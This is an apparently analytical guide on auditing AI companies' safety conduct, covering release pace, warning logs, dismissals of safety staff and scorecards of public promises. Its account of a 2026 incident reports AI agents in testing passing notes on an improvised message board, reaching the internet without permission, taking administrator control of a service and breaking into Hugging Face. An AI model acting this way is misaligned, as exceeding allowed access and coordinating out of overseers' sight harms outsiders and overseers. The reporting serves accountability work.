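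Staff numbers need to be checked in the same way, because a team can disappear in a reorganisation. Google promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team, but layoffs in January 2023 removed at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programmes. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 and that its Mission Alignment team, the successor to Superalignment, ended in February 2026. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Comparing lists of the team's members from June and August, with the share of time each person spent on catastrophic risks, would show who was right.

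### The pace of releases in 2026

The Bard and Superalignment cases are too old to show how Google or OpenAI behaves today. The most direct recent evidence about pace is Mark Chen's July 2026 memo on the merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams. Maxwell Zeff of Wired, who saw the memo, quotes the line "release cycles have come down greatly". In the same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, which the company said showed more worrying misaligned behaviour than earlier models.

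Chen's admission is good evidence because it was unflattering to the company and he wrote it for colleagues. But it concerns the time between releases and doesn't show whether OpenAI cut any tests. GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra launched publicly on 9 July, 3 September and 17 November, gaps of eight weeks and nearly eleven. Suppose a full round of safety tests takes four weeks, and fixing a serious fault and testing again takes two more. An eight-week cycle then leaves two weeks to spare, but a six-week cycle leaves none, and the first serious fault will force the company to choose between the date and the repair. An examiner can do this calculation with a company's real figures to see the conflict before it happens.

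Release cycles can be short without commercial pressure. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day worked by a human. A company with that much help will build things faster even without such pressure. But rivals clearly matter too. According to Dataconomy, Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025, three years after Google declared one.

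Companies can also move a release date when somebody powerful enough asks. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. A manager who tells the safety team that a launch can't be delayed should have to explain why it could be delayed for the government.

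OpenAI's leaders have begun to argue for a slower pace. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed. Altman later took employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. Leaders can make such statements without changing a schedule. Comparing launch plans from before and after the statements would show whether anyone added time for testing.

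### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson thinks the trouble lies in OpenAI's culture, not just in any one schedule. He spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response, a method it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows as systems become more capable. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports his conclusion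 that AI needs safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

His main example is the Hugging Face break-in. A Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, describes a second failure soon afterwards, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. A monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but did not stop the run, and two and a half hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. Robinson also writes that he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. He recommends that AI companies borrow what the aviation and nuclear industries know, and that they develop the science to ensure that models act safely when nobody is watching before they build much more capable systems. He expects the push for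 this to come from outside the companies, because people inside are too busy sprinting to consider big changes.

The first half of his objection is mostly arithmetic. If each release has an independent 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one is about 22% over 12 releases and 64% over 50. But this is true of any imperfect method, including the nuclear industry's, so it can't be a reason to prefer one over another.

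Trial and error keeps people safe only while the chance of failure falls faster than the damage from each failure grows. A company that makes ten releases a year, each with a 10% chance of a failure that does $1 million of damage, should expect $1 million of damage a year. If it learns from its mistakes and halves the chance of failure, but its models become so capable that a failure does $10 million of damage, the expected damage rises to $5 million a year.

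### The case for gradual release

Defenders of iterative deployment reply that some problems appear only in use. Millions of people do things with a model that no tester would think of, and the company can fix what it finds while the stakes are still fairly low. Altman and Brockman argued in 2024 for "a very tight feedback loop" and for learning from evidence rather than theory. Chen has said that deployment makes the company's science faster and more rigorous. In 2023, some Google employees also wanted the public to have new technology as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it.

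OpenAI's release process missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update, but within days of the launch the company could see that something was wrong. Anyone who wants to prove a model safe before release has to rely on laboratory tests, and these may be getting less informative now that models often remark that they are probably being tested.

However, several of OpenAI's testers had sensed that the update was off, and a release to a few thousand volunteers might have revealed as much as a release to everybody. The argument for *gradual* release is stronger than the argument for the releases that companies often use it to justify.

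Gradual release is the better method under four conditions:

- The first users are few, or the model's powers are limited, so that an early failure does little damage.
- The company will notice a failure quickly.
- It can stop the model and undo the harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.
- It has time to learn from one release before it makes the next.

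If any of these conditions is missing, Robinson's argument applies. It is strongest where a single failure could be irreversible, because there would be no chance to try again. A chatbot that flatters people meets the conditions reasonably well, but an agent that can break into computers may not. In the incident with the monitor, the company noticed at once but took two and a half hours to act, a long time given how fast the software works.

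The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, before any release, so it isn't evidence that gradual release to the public fails. But it does undermine the assumption that trials start small, since the agents harmed outsiders at the stage that was meant to be safe. Robinson's claim about growing scale rests on a handful of incidents, and a flattering chatbot in 2025 followed by a break-in in 2026 isn't enough to show a trend. His claim is plausible mainly because more capable models can do more damage.

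OpenAI replies that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down, and this is true of Astra in August and GPT-6.1 in September. The reply would be more persuasive if it included numbers. Before each launch, a company that relies on iterative deployment ought to be able to state the worst failure it considers likely, how long it would take to notice that failure, and how long it would take to stop it. Without those estimates, the company cannot know whether the risk of the next trial is acceptable.

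## Following a warning, and what happens to the person who raised it

In several of the failures described so far, somebody noticed the problem in time. OpenAI's testers sensed that the flattering version of GPT-4o was off, and Google's reviewers concluded that Bard wasn't ready, but both companies launched anyway. To learn what normally happens to warnings at a company, an examiner needs a sample of past ones and a record of how each ended, because any company can name a warning it handled well and its critics can usually name one it handled badly.

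### The warning log

1. Gather the warnings of the past 18 months. They turn up in emails to managers, comments on test results, the company's reporting channel, alerts from monitoring software, bug reports from outsiders and exit interviews.
2. Draw about 20 of them at random. If the company chooses the sample, it will probably choose warnings that ended well.
3. For each one, write down who received it, how long that person took to answer, whether they gave reasons in writing, what changed, and what became of whoever raised it.
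4. Show each entry to the person who raised the warning, and ask what is missing.

An automatic reply doesn't count as an answer. Here are four entries from an invented company:

| Warning | Who received it | Time to answer | Written reasons | What changed | The person a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives children doses of medicine | Head of safety | 2 days | Yes | Launch moved by a week | Promoted |
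| Model could help counterfeiters | Safety committee | 4 days | Yes, a test found no effect | Nothing | Same job |
| Staff switched off logging during a test | The engineer's manager | 5 weeks | No | Nothing | Same job |
| Voice feature can imitate relatives | A mailbox that nobody read | No answer | No | Nothing | Contract not renewed |

The counterfeiting entry is a good one even though nothing changed, because somebody with authority checked the concern and explained the result. Many warnings are mistaken, and a company that acted on all of them would never launch anything. The share of warnings that got a reasoned answer from someone who could have acted is therefore a much better measure than the share that changed something.

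The voice feature entry looks worst, but its last column is hard to interpret without a comparison. If the company let half its contractors go that year, the one who raised this warning may have left for ordinary reasons. With 20 entries, the examiner can compare the promotions and departures of people who raised warnings with those of colleagues in similar jobs who raised none.

A company's files contain only the warnings somebody wrote down and kept. To estimate how many are missing, the examiner can ask ten employees in private to describe the last serious concern they raised, then look for those ten concerns in the files. If the files hold 30 warnings, including four of the ten, they contain roughly 40% of the concerns staff raised, and the true total is about 75. This estimate is rough because the ten employees may not be typical, but a large gap would mean that most concerns are never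 recorded where anyone can follow them up.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 suits this method well, because OpenAI published the dates. The company was training and testing AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own. It meant most of them to work separately and many of them to have no internet access. The technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August gives this sequence:

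| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and saw agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
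| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
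| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Investigated and began to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

The break-in happened 46 days after the May observation and 14 days after the June alert. OpenAI took nine more days to discover that its own agents were responsible, and for part of that time it was asking about the attack as a possible victim.

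Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. These failures need different remedies. In May a team saw the problem, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. In June the responders understood a good deal of what was happening, but somebody judged that it wasn't serious enough to stop the test.

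The message board is the clearest example. The May team had seen an agent use it, and the June responders had traced an alert to it. Yet on 5 July the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Nobody seems to have hidden anything, so this is the kind of structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe. The log needs to record who received each warning, because one team at OpenAI knew about the message board in May but the people who decided in July to restart the tests did not.

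That restart is harder to defend than the June decision. In June, the on-call staff saw agents hacking during a hacking test and could reasonably wonder whether this was simply part of the test. By 5 July, the responders knew that agents had taken control of a service outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI had closed the routes it had found and presumably believed this was enough. It resumed the tests two days later, and the following day the agents were back on the internet. An examiner would want to know who approved the restart and whether anyone showed that person the June alert.

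### How much hindsight excuses

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its accompanying statement the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have", which is more candid because it accepts fault. OpenAI also conceded in the statement that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

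Both documents add that the company is speaking with hindsight. That is fair, but we can check how alarming the June alert would have looked at the time.

One way to check whether the warning only looks obvious in hindsight is to count similar alerts. If the security tool raised 200 a month and all the others were harmless, the on-call staff made an ordinary decision that happened to go badly. If it raised only three a month, they should have looked harder. Another way is to take the June file, remove everything that happened later, mix it with ten harmless alerts, and give them all to security engineers from another company. If most of them would have stopped the test, hindsight is a weak excuse. OpenAI could do both in a week or two with records it already has.

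The unauthorised internet access observed in May came from an environment built to prevent it, so it breached OpenAI's own controls on the day it happened, regardless of what followed. Someone should have been required to decide what to do about it.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on continuing the activity, whereas in June the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

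The rule could still fail in practice if most alarms are false, because tired responders will learn to call them false quickly and the 30 minutes will rarely run out. The useful figures are how many severe alerts OpenAI has had since August, how many led to a pause, and how often staff later changed their minds about an alert they had called false. The count should also include the slow shutdown Robinson described, if it happened after the rule took effect.

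### Two employees who emailed the executives

That sequence comes entirely from OpenAI's own account, which concentrates on what monitoring tools and responders noticed. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported an earlier warning that the company had not mentioned. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of the article, describes how two employees emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

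The newspaper saw the messages, so the evidence for the exchange is fairly solid. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes only from two anonymous people. "Ignored" is slightly the wrong word, since the executives did reply. In the log, this would be a warning that reached people with the power to act, got an answer with a reason, and changed nothing. It would be a bad entry because of the reason they gave. They could have said that the monitoring was adequate or that a better system was coming, but they cited the release date, which had no bearing on whether the employees were right.

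The employees seem to have been right, at least in part. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble. In August, the company acknowledged that it had not run this software on the tests involved in the incident. It calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the emails concerned the same kind of tests, the employees had identified the gap months in advance.

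The fullest account of OpenAI's reply to the newspaper is a Chinese summary, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that the company takes every report and concern seriously, has dedicated channels for raising safety risks, and acts at once on flaws that outside researchers submit. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

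Outside researchers gave a different account, saying OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of bugs they had found. Some of the bugs let them read employees' internal communications, and others would have exposed source code and users' chats. The dates of those reports and of the company's first substantive replies would show who is right. According to the same summary, staff named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as the main decision-makers on daily security matters. An examiner would first find out whether the two emails reached either of them.

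### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and it blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. The state makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes something but has not yet proved it.

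OpenAI has conceded much of the narrowest allegation by accepting, in its own statement, that early signals should have triggered a response. The disagreement is over what its leaders knew. The state says OpenAI *knowingly* developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, which is the calculating-manager explanation that Vaughan came to doubt at NASA. That explanation and drift could both be true of OpenAI. The published timeline fits drift better, with separate teams each holding part of the picture. The two emails fit the state's version better, because in that exchange somebody told executives about the problem and they put the schedule first.

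The state's complaint says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's published account, the company's own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed the link. An examiner should therefore not repeat the complaint's wording as established fact. OpenAI was late in either version, because Hugging Face's public announcement came first.

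According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's original admission isn't public, and the seriousness of the figure depends on what the company counted. It might have counted both an agent that opened one forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a foreign database. It also isn't clear how many tests the company ran, and 80 incidents in a few thousand runs would be far worse than 80 in a hundred million.

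The figure is useful for a warning log however an incident is defined, because it means OpenAI has a list of more than 80 events. An examiner could sample 20 and ask who noticed each one, whom they told, and how long it took someone to stop the test. If staff escalated most of them within a day, the Hugging Face incident was an exception. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give it details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

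OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Pusateri's reply that the company has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to. He said the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and listed the technical and independent reports that the company had published. Anthropic did disclose similar break-ins. That would be a good defence against a claim that OpenAI is unusually bad, but it doesn't explain why the May and June warnings had no effect.

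### Dismissals with two explanations

The last column of the log, which records what happened to the person, is the hardest to fill in accurately, because a company that dismisses someone who raised concerns nearly always gives a reason other than the concerns, and that reason is sometimes true.

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, shows how hard it can be to tell whether someone who raised a warning resigned or was fired. In late 2020 Gebru and colleagues wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, but she said it had fired her.

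Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had overlooked relevant research, and that the team had submitted it for review a day before the deadline when the rules required two weeks. Colleagues replied that reviewers often approved papers at very short notice. Google can easily settle this part of the dispute because it has a record of when every paper was submitted and approved. If reviewers routinely waived the two-week rule for other papers, lateness wasn't the real reason for objecting to this one.

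In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell as well. It said she had moved confidential documents and private data about other employees out of the company. According to press reports at the time, she had been using a program to search her own messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. If so, Mitchell may have broken a rule while pursuing a legitimate complaint.

OpenAI's dismissals in the autumn of 2026 follow a similar pattern. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had parted with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine its agents' behaviour.

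Each of the three has described the reason they were given:

- Korbak says a manager told him that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He got nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked company secrets. He denies this.
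- Wang, a programme manager, says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do.

OpenAI maintains that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says that each broke the rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company also shared a memo in which a research leader agreed with the former employees' safety recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

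The three published a joint letter on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to The Information, and feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's access. That has not happened so far, and in November OpenAI made METR one of its embedded assessors. This counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted to get rid of METR, but it doesn't show why the company dismissed the three.

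Outsiders can't settle the matter from the public evidence. An employer has some good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, including the employee's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Those reasons don't apply to telling the employee, and if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI did not give him enough detail to answer the charge. That is a warning sign even if he did break a rule, because his colleagues can't tell what they have to avoid. Staff who don't know what is allowed will probably talk less to outside evaluators than the company itself would like.

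An examiner with access could start with the written rules on what staff could share with METR, then read the messages Korbak sent. For Wang, the IT request would show whether she asked the company to remove her access, and the mailbox's log would show whether she opened any messages after she stopped needing them. Her public explanation of why she had access doesn't establish whether she used it. The date OpenAI began investigating each person also matters, because an investigation is much more credible if it began before anyone objected to anything.

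When an organisation dismisses someone who raised a warning, the most useful comparison is with how it treated others who did what that person was dismissed for. Google and OpenAI have both cited the handling of information as grounds for dismissal. OpenAI did so in April 2024 when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had sent board members a memo about weak security. He said the supposed leak was a harmless planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure.

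An innocent explanation for the pattern is that safety staff work with outsiders more than most employees do, so they have more opportunities to share too much. The other explanation is that the rules on information are so broad that a company can find a breach by almost anybody it looks at closely. To choose between them, an examiner would check who was reprimanded and who was dismissed for the last 20 breaches of the policy across all departments. If product managers who sent slides to a supplier only got an email reminding them of the rules, the policy was probably not the whole reason the safety staff were dismissed.

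### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon's case is unusual because his employer largely agreed with him. He was a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 with seven posts on X, writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) lists unsafe development practices and a tendency to underestimate what AI can do among his worries.

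Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, chief executive Dario Amodei then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building more capable models.

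It is a good sign that a senior employee could say this in public, and few companies would tolerate it. But agreement means little unless it changes something, and a company can become comfortable discussing a danger while continuing exactly as before. The "what changed" column of the log is the one that matters here. Amodei promised the same month to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, which is a real change, although the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon's resignation caused it.

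Coxon's complaint is also hard to log because it concerns the companies' whole strategy, and no single launch or test result would confirm or refute it. He told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This is a general argument about incentives, and it could be right without describing anything that happened to a particular model. Someone examining one of Anthropic's releases would learn more by asking him which corners he saw people cut, when he told a manager, and what the manager answered.

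### Reading a run of departures

People leave all teams, and in AI they leave often because rivals offer them a great deal of money. Several departures from a safety team are therefore not proof of a crisis, though news reports often treat them that way. The first step is to work out how many departures would be normal.

Suppose that 15% of a company's technical staff leave each year and its safety team has 40 members. If the team's members leave at the same rate and decide independently, six will leave in an average year, eight or more in about one year in four, and twelve or more in about one year in 80. Eight departures would therefore not suggest a problem, but twelve would need an explanation. That explanation may have nothing to do with safety. People often leave together, to start a company or follow a manager they like, so clusters are more common than this calculation implies. It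 helps to know where they went, because twelve departures to one start-up are weaker evidence of a safety problem than twelve separate departures by people with no job to go to.

The seniority of the people who leave also matters, and a count of departures doesn't show it. If the only two people who had ever delayed a launch are among those who left, the team has lost most of its influence even if turnover was average.

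Next, the examiner should separate the reasons people stated from the reasons others inferred. Coxon and Robinson each explained publicly why they had left, although people don't always know or tell the whole truth about their motives. Most people who leave write a cheerful message about a new chapter, and commentators then guess at their reasons. If someone gave no reason for leaving, the examiner should record that.

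Claims about dismissals also need to be separated into evidence and inference. Wang's account of what OpenAI told her is first-hand evidence. Her conclusion that anyone who raises concerns "could be next" and Balesni's belief that the company dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its interests are both inferences. OpenAI's denial comes from the party that knows the reason best and has the most to lose by admitting a bad one. The claim that the dismissals frightened colleagues can be checked more directly. If staff filed 30 safety concerns per month before October and ten per month afterwards, with the same amount of testing under way, they probably became more cautious.

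Money can influence everyone involved. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving. People rarely give up a lot of money to say something they don't believe, so this makes his sincerity more credible, but sincere people can still be badly mistaken about risk. Other critics gain from leaving, through a job with a rival, donations to a new organisation, or attention they would never get as employees.

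Employees who stay have interests as well. Those with shares in a company about to go public stand to lose money if it looks reckless, and that includes the colleagues a journalist might call to check a critic's story. The company has the same interest, and also a reason to describe anyone who criticises it publicly when they leave as a rule-breaker. An examiner can't find a witness without a stake, but can ask each one what they own, what they gave up, and who pays them now.

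### Why silence is weak evidence

All these interests make people more likely to say nothing, and OpenAI once wrote them into its exit paperwork. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that even mentioning the agreement would break it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, declined to sign and said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

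Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by him, that gave OpenAI such powers over employees' shares. Within days the company told former staff it would not cancel their shares, released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, and removed the clause from its standard departure papers.

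Altman may well have signed the documents without reading that part, as busy executives do. But regardless of who knew, many former employees had signed away the right to speak and could not even say so. Someone who examined OpenAI in early 2024 might therefore have noticed how few former employees criticised it and been wrongly reassured.

A year without public objections is only weak evidence that an AI company is well run. Suppose that in a given year somebody publicly objects at 10% of well-run companies and 30% of badly run ones. An examiner who starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be either, and hears no objection all year, should lower the chance that it's badly run from 50% to about 44%. A public objection would have raised it to 75%. If exit agreements reduce public objections at badly run companies from 30% to 12%, silence lowers the chance only from 50% to about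 49%. These figures are invented, but an objection will be stronger evidence than silence as long as most people keep quiet most of the time, even at companies in serious trouble.

Silence from a company's employees is weak evidence that none of them objected. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring told the New York Times only after the attack, and they did so anonymously. Until then, outsiders would have seen no objection. Laws that protect whistleblowers may make some people more willing to speak up, but they can't restore a friendship with a manager or a place on an interesting project.

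A lack of complaints is more informative when staff have an easy and safe way to complain. An examiner can offer one by interviewing staff in private, choosing them at random so that nobody has to volunteer, and asking them all the same questions. If 20 people interviewed this way raise no concerns, that is some evidence that they have none. Before the interviews, the examiner should read the company's standard employment and departure agreements, including older versions that may still bind people, and get a written promise that the company will not enforce any clause that would stop an employee from answering.

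## Comparing public promises with practice

Anyone can compare what a company promised in public with what it did afterwards, whereas private interviews need the company's cooperation. A journalist with no inside access can make the comparison nearly as well as a regulator, at least when there is public evidence of whether the company kept its promise.

### How to test a promise

1. Save a dated copy of the promise. Companies edit their web pages, and the wording on the day of the release is the one that counts.
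2. Rewrite it as a statement that could turn out to be false, with a named company, an action and a deadline.
3. Before looking for evidence, write down which record would exist if the company had kept the promise. Otherwise it's tempting to find a document that sounds relevant and stop there.
4. Look for that record, and mark the promise kept, broken, changed or unverifiable.

"Changed" means the company withdrew or narrowed the promise before it fell due. "Unverifiable" means outsiders can't see the record, or the wording is too vague for any record to show whether the company kept the promise. The Mistral and xAI examples below come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026).

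| Promise | Testable statement | Record | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will publish its findings with each frontier model | A system card for GPT-6.2 appeared by 17 November 2026, the release date | The card's date | Kept, for this model |
| Mistral, a French developer, will publish a safety framework, as it agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul | The framework appeared by February 2025, the agreed deadline | Mistral's website | Broken |
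| Anthropic will pause if it can't put adequate protections in place in time | No model passed a danger threshold without them | Risk reports and release dates | Changed in February 2026 |
| xAI has "appropriate information security standards" | None, since xAI does not define "appropriate" | None | Unverifiable |

Suppose a company made 20 promises. It kept eight, broke two and changed four, and nobody can verify the other six. Its managers can say that it kept eight of the ten that anyone could test, and its critics can say that it kept eight of 20, so an examiner should report all four counts.

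### A disputed promise about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" danger level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. A reviewer can check the system card, which is the public record, for evidence that OpenAI had those safeguards in place on release day.

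The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place measures that its own framework required. It accused the company of breaking the framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that since January 2026 has required large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, without claiming to have the safeguards. It said it hadn't needed them because the framework requires them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had found no such autonomy, and its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

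Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not be sure that the newer model lacked the ability. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes.

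OpenAI broke the promise as critics read it. OpenAI's own reading makes the promise depend on an ability that the company can't measure directly, so outsiders can't verify it. The fairest mark is probably "changed", since OpenAI published this narrower reading along with the model that benefited from it. That mark would be unfair if OpenAI's staff had always read the clause that way. An examiner with access could check this in the Safety Advisory Group's papers, especially any written before the model's cybersecurity results came in.

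California's Attorney General enforces SB 53. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

### Three scorecards

Checking every promise of every company would take months. Three groups have done part of the work, and each measured something different.

Stelling and her colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the text of 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework got between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Anthropic came top with 34%, OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard is deliberately demanding, but most companies could score much higher by copying provisions from the others. A company that used the best existing provision for every criterion would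 score 54%.

Scores for risk culture were especially low, with eight of the 12 companies at 10% or less. Nvidia got the highest score, 75%, for promising regular safety drills and making risk part of engineers' daily work. Anthropic got 50% for compulsory training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Neither has much to do with whether staff can object to a launch. The separate scores for speaking up are more relevant. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, got 90% because they promise anonymous reporting channels, and OpenAI got 25% because it mentions a whistleblower policy in its framework but does not rule out retaliation. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

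In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured disclosure. They split eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models. They then looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

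Two researchers scored every indicator separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of them, mostly because the commitments were so vague. Small gaps between companies, such as OpenAI's 25 indicators against Anthropic's 24, therefore mean little. Some points were also very easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, several of them because they made no models that generate either.

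The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest of the three to measuring conduct. For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including current harms and governance. They used public documents, research, news reports and a voluntary company survey. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got above a D+ on existential safety, which concerns the control of far more powerful AI.

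| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | Disclosure (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not scored | F |

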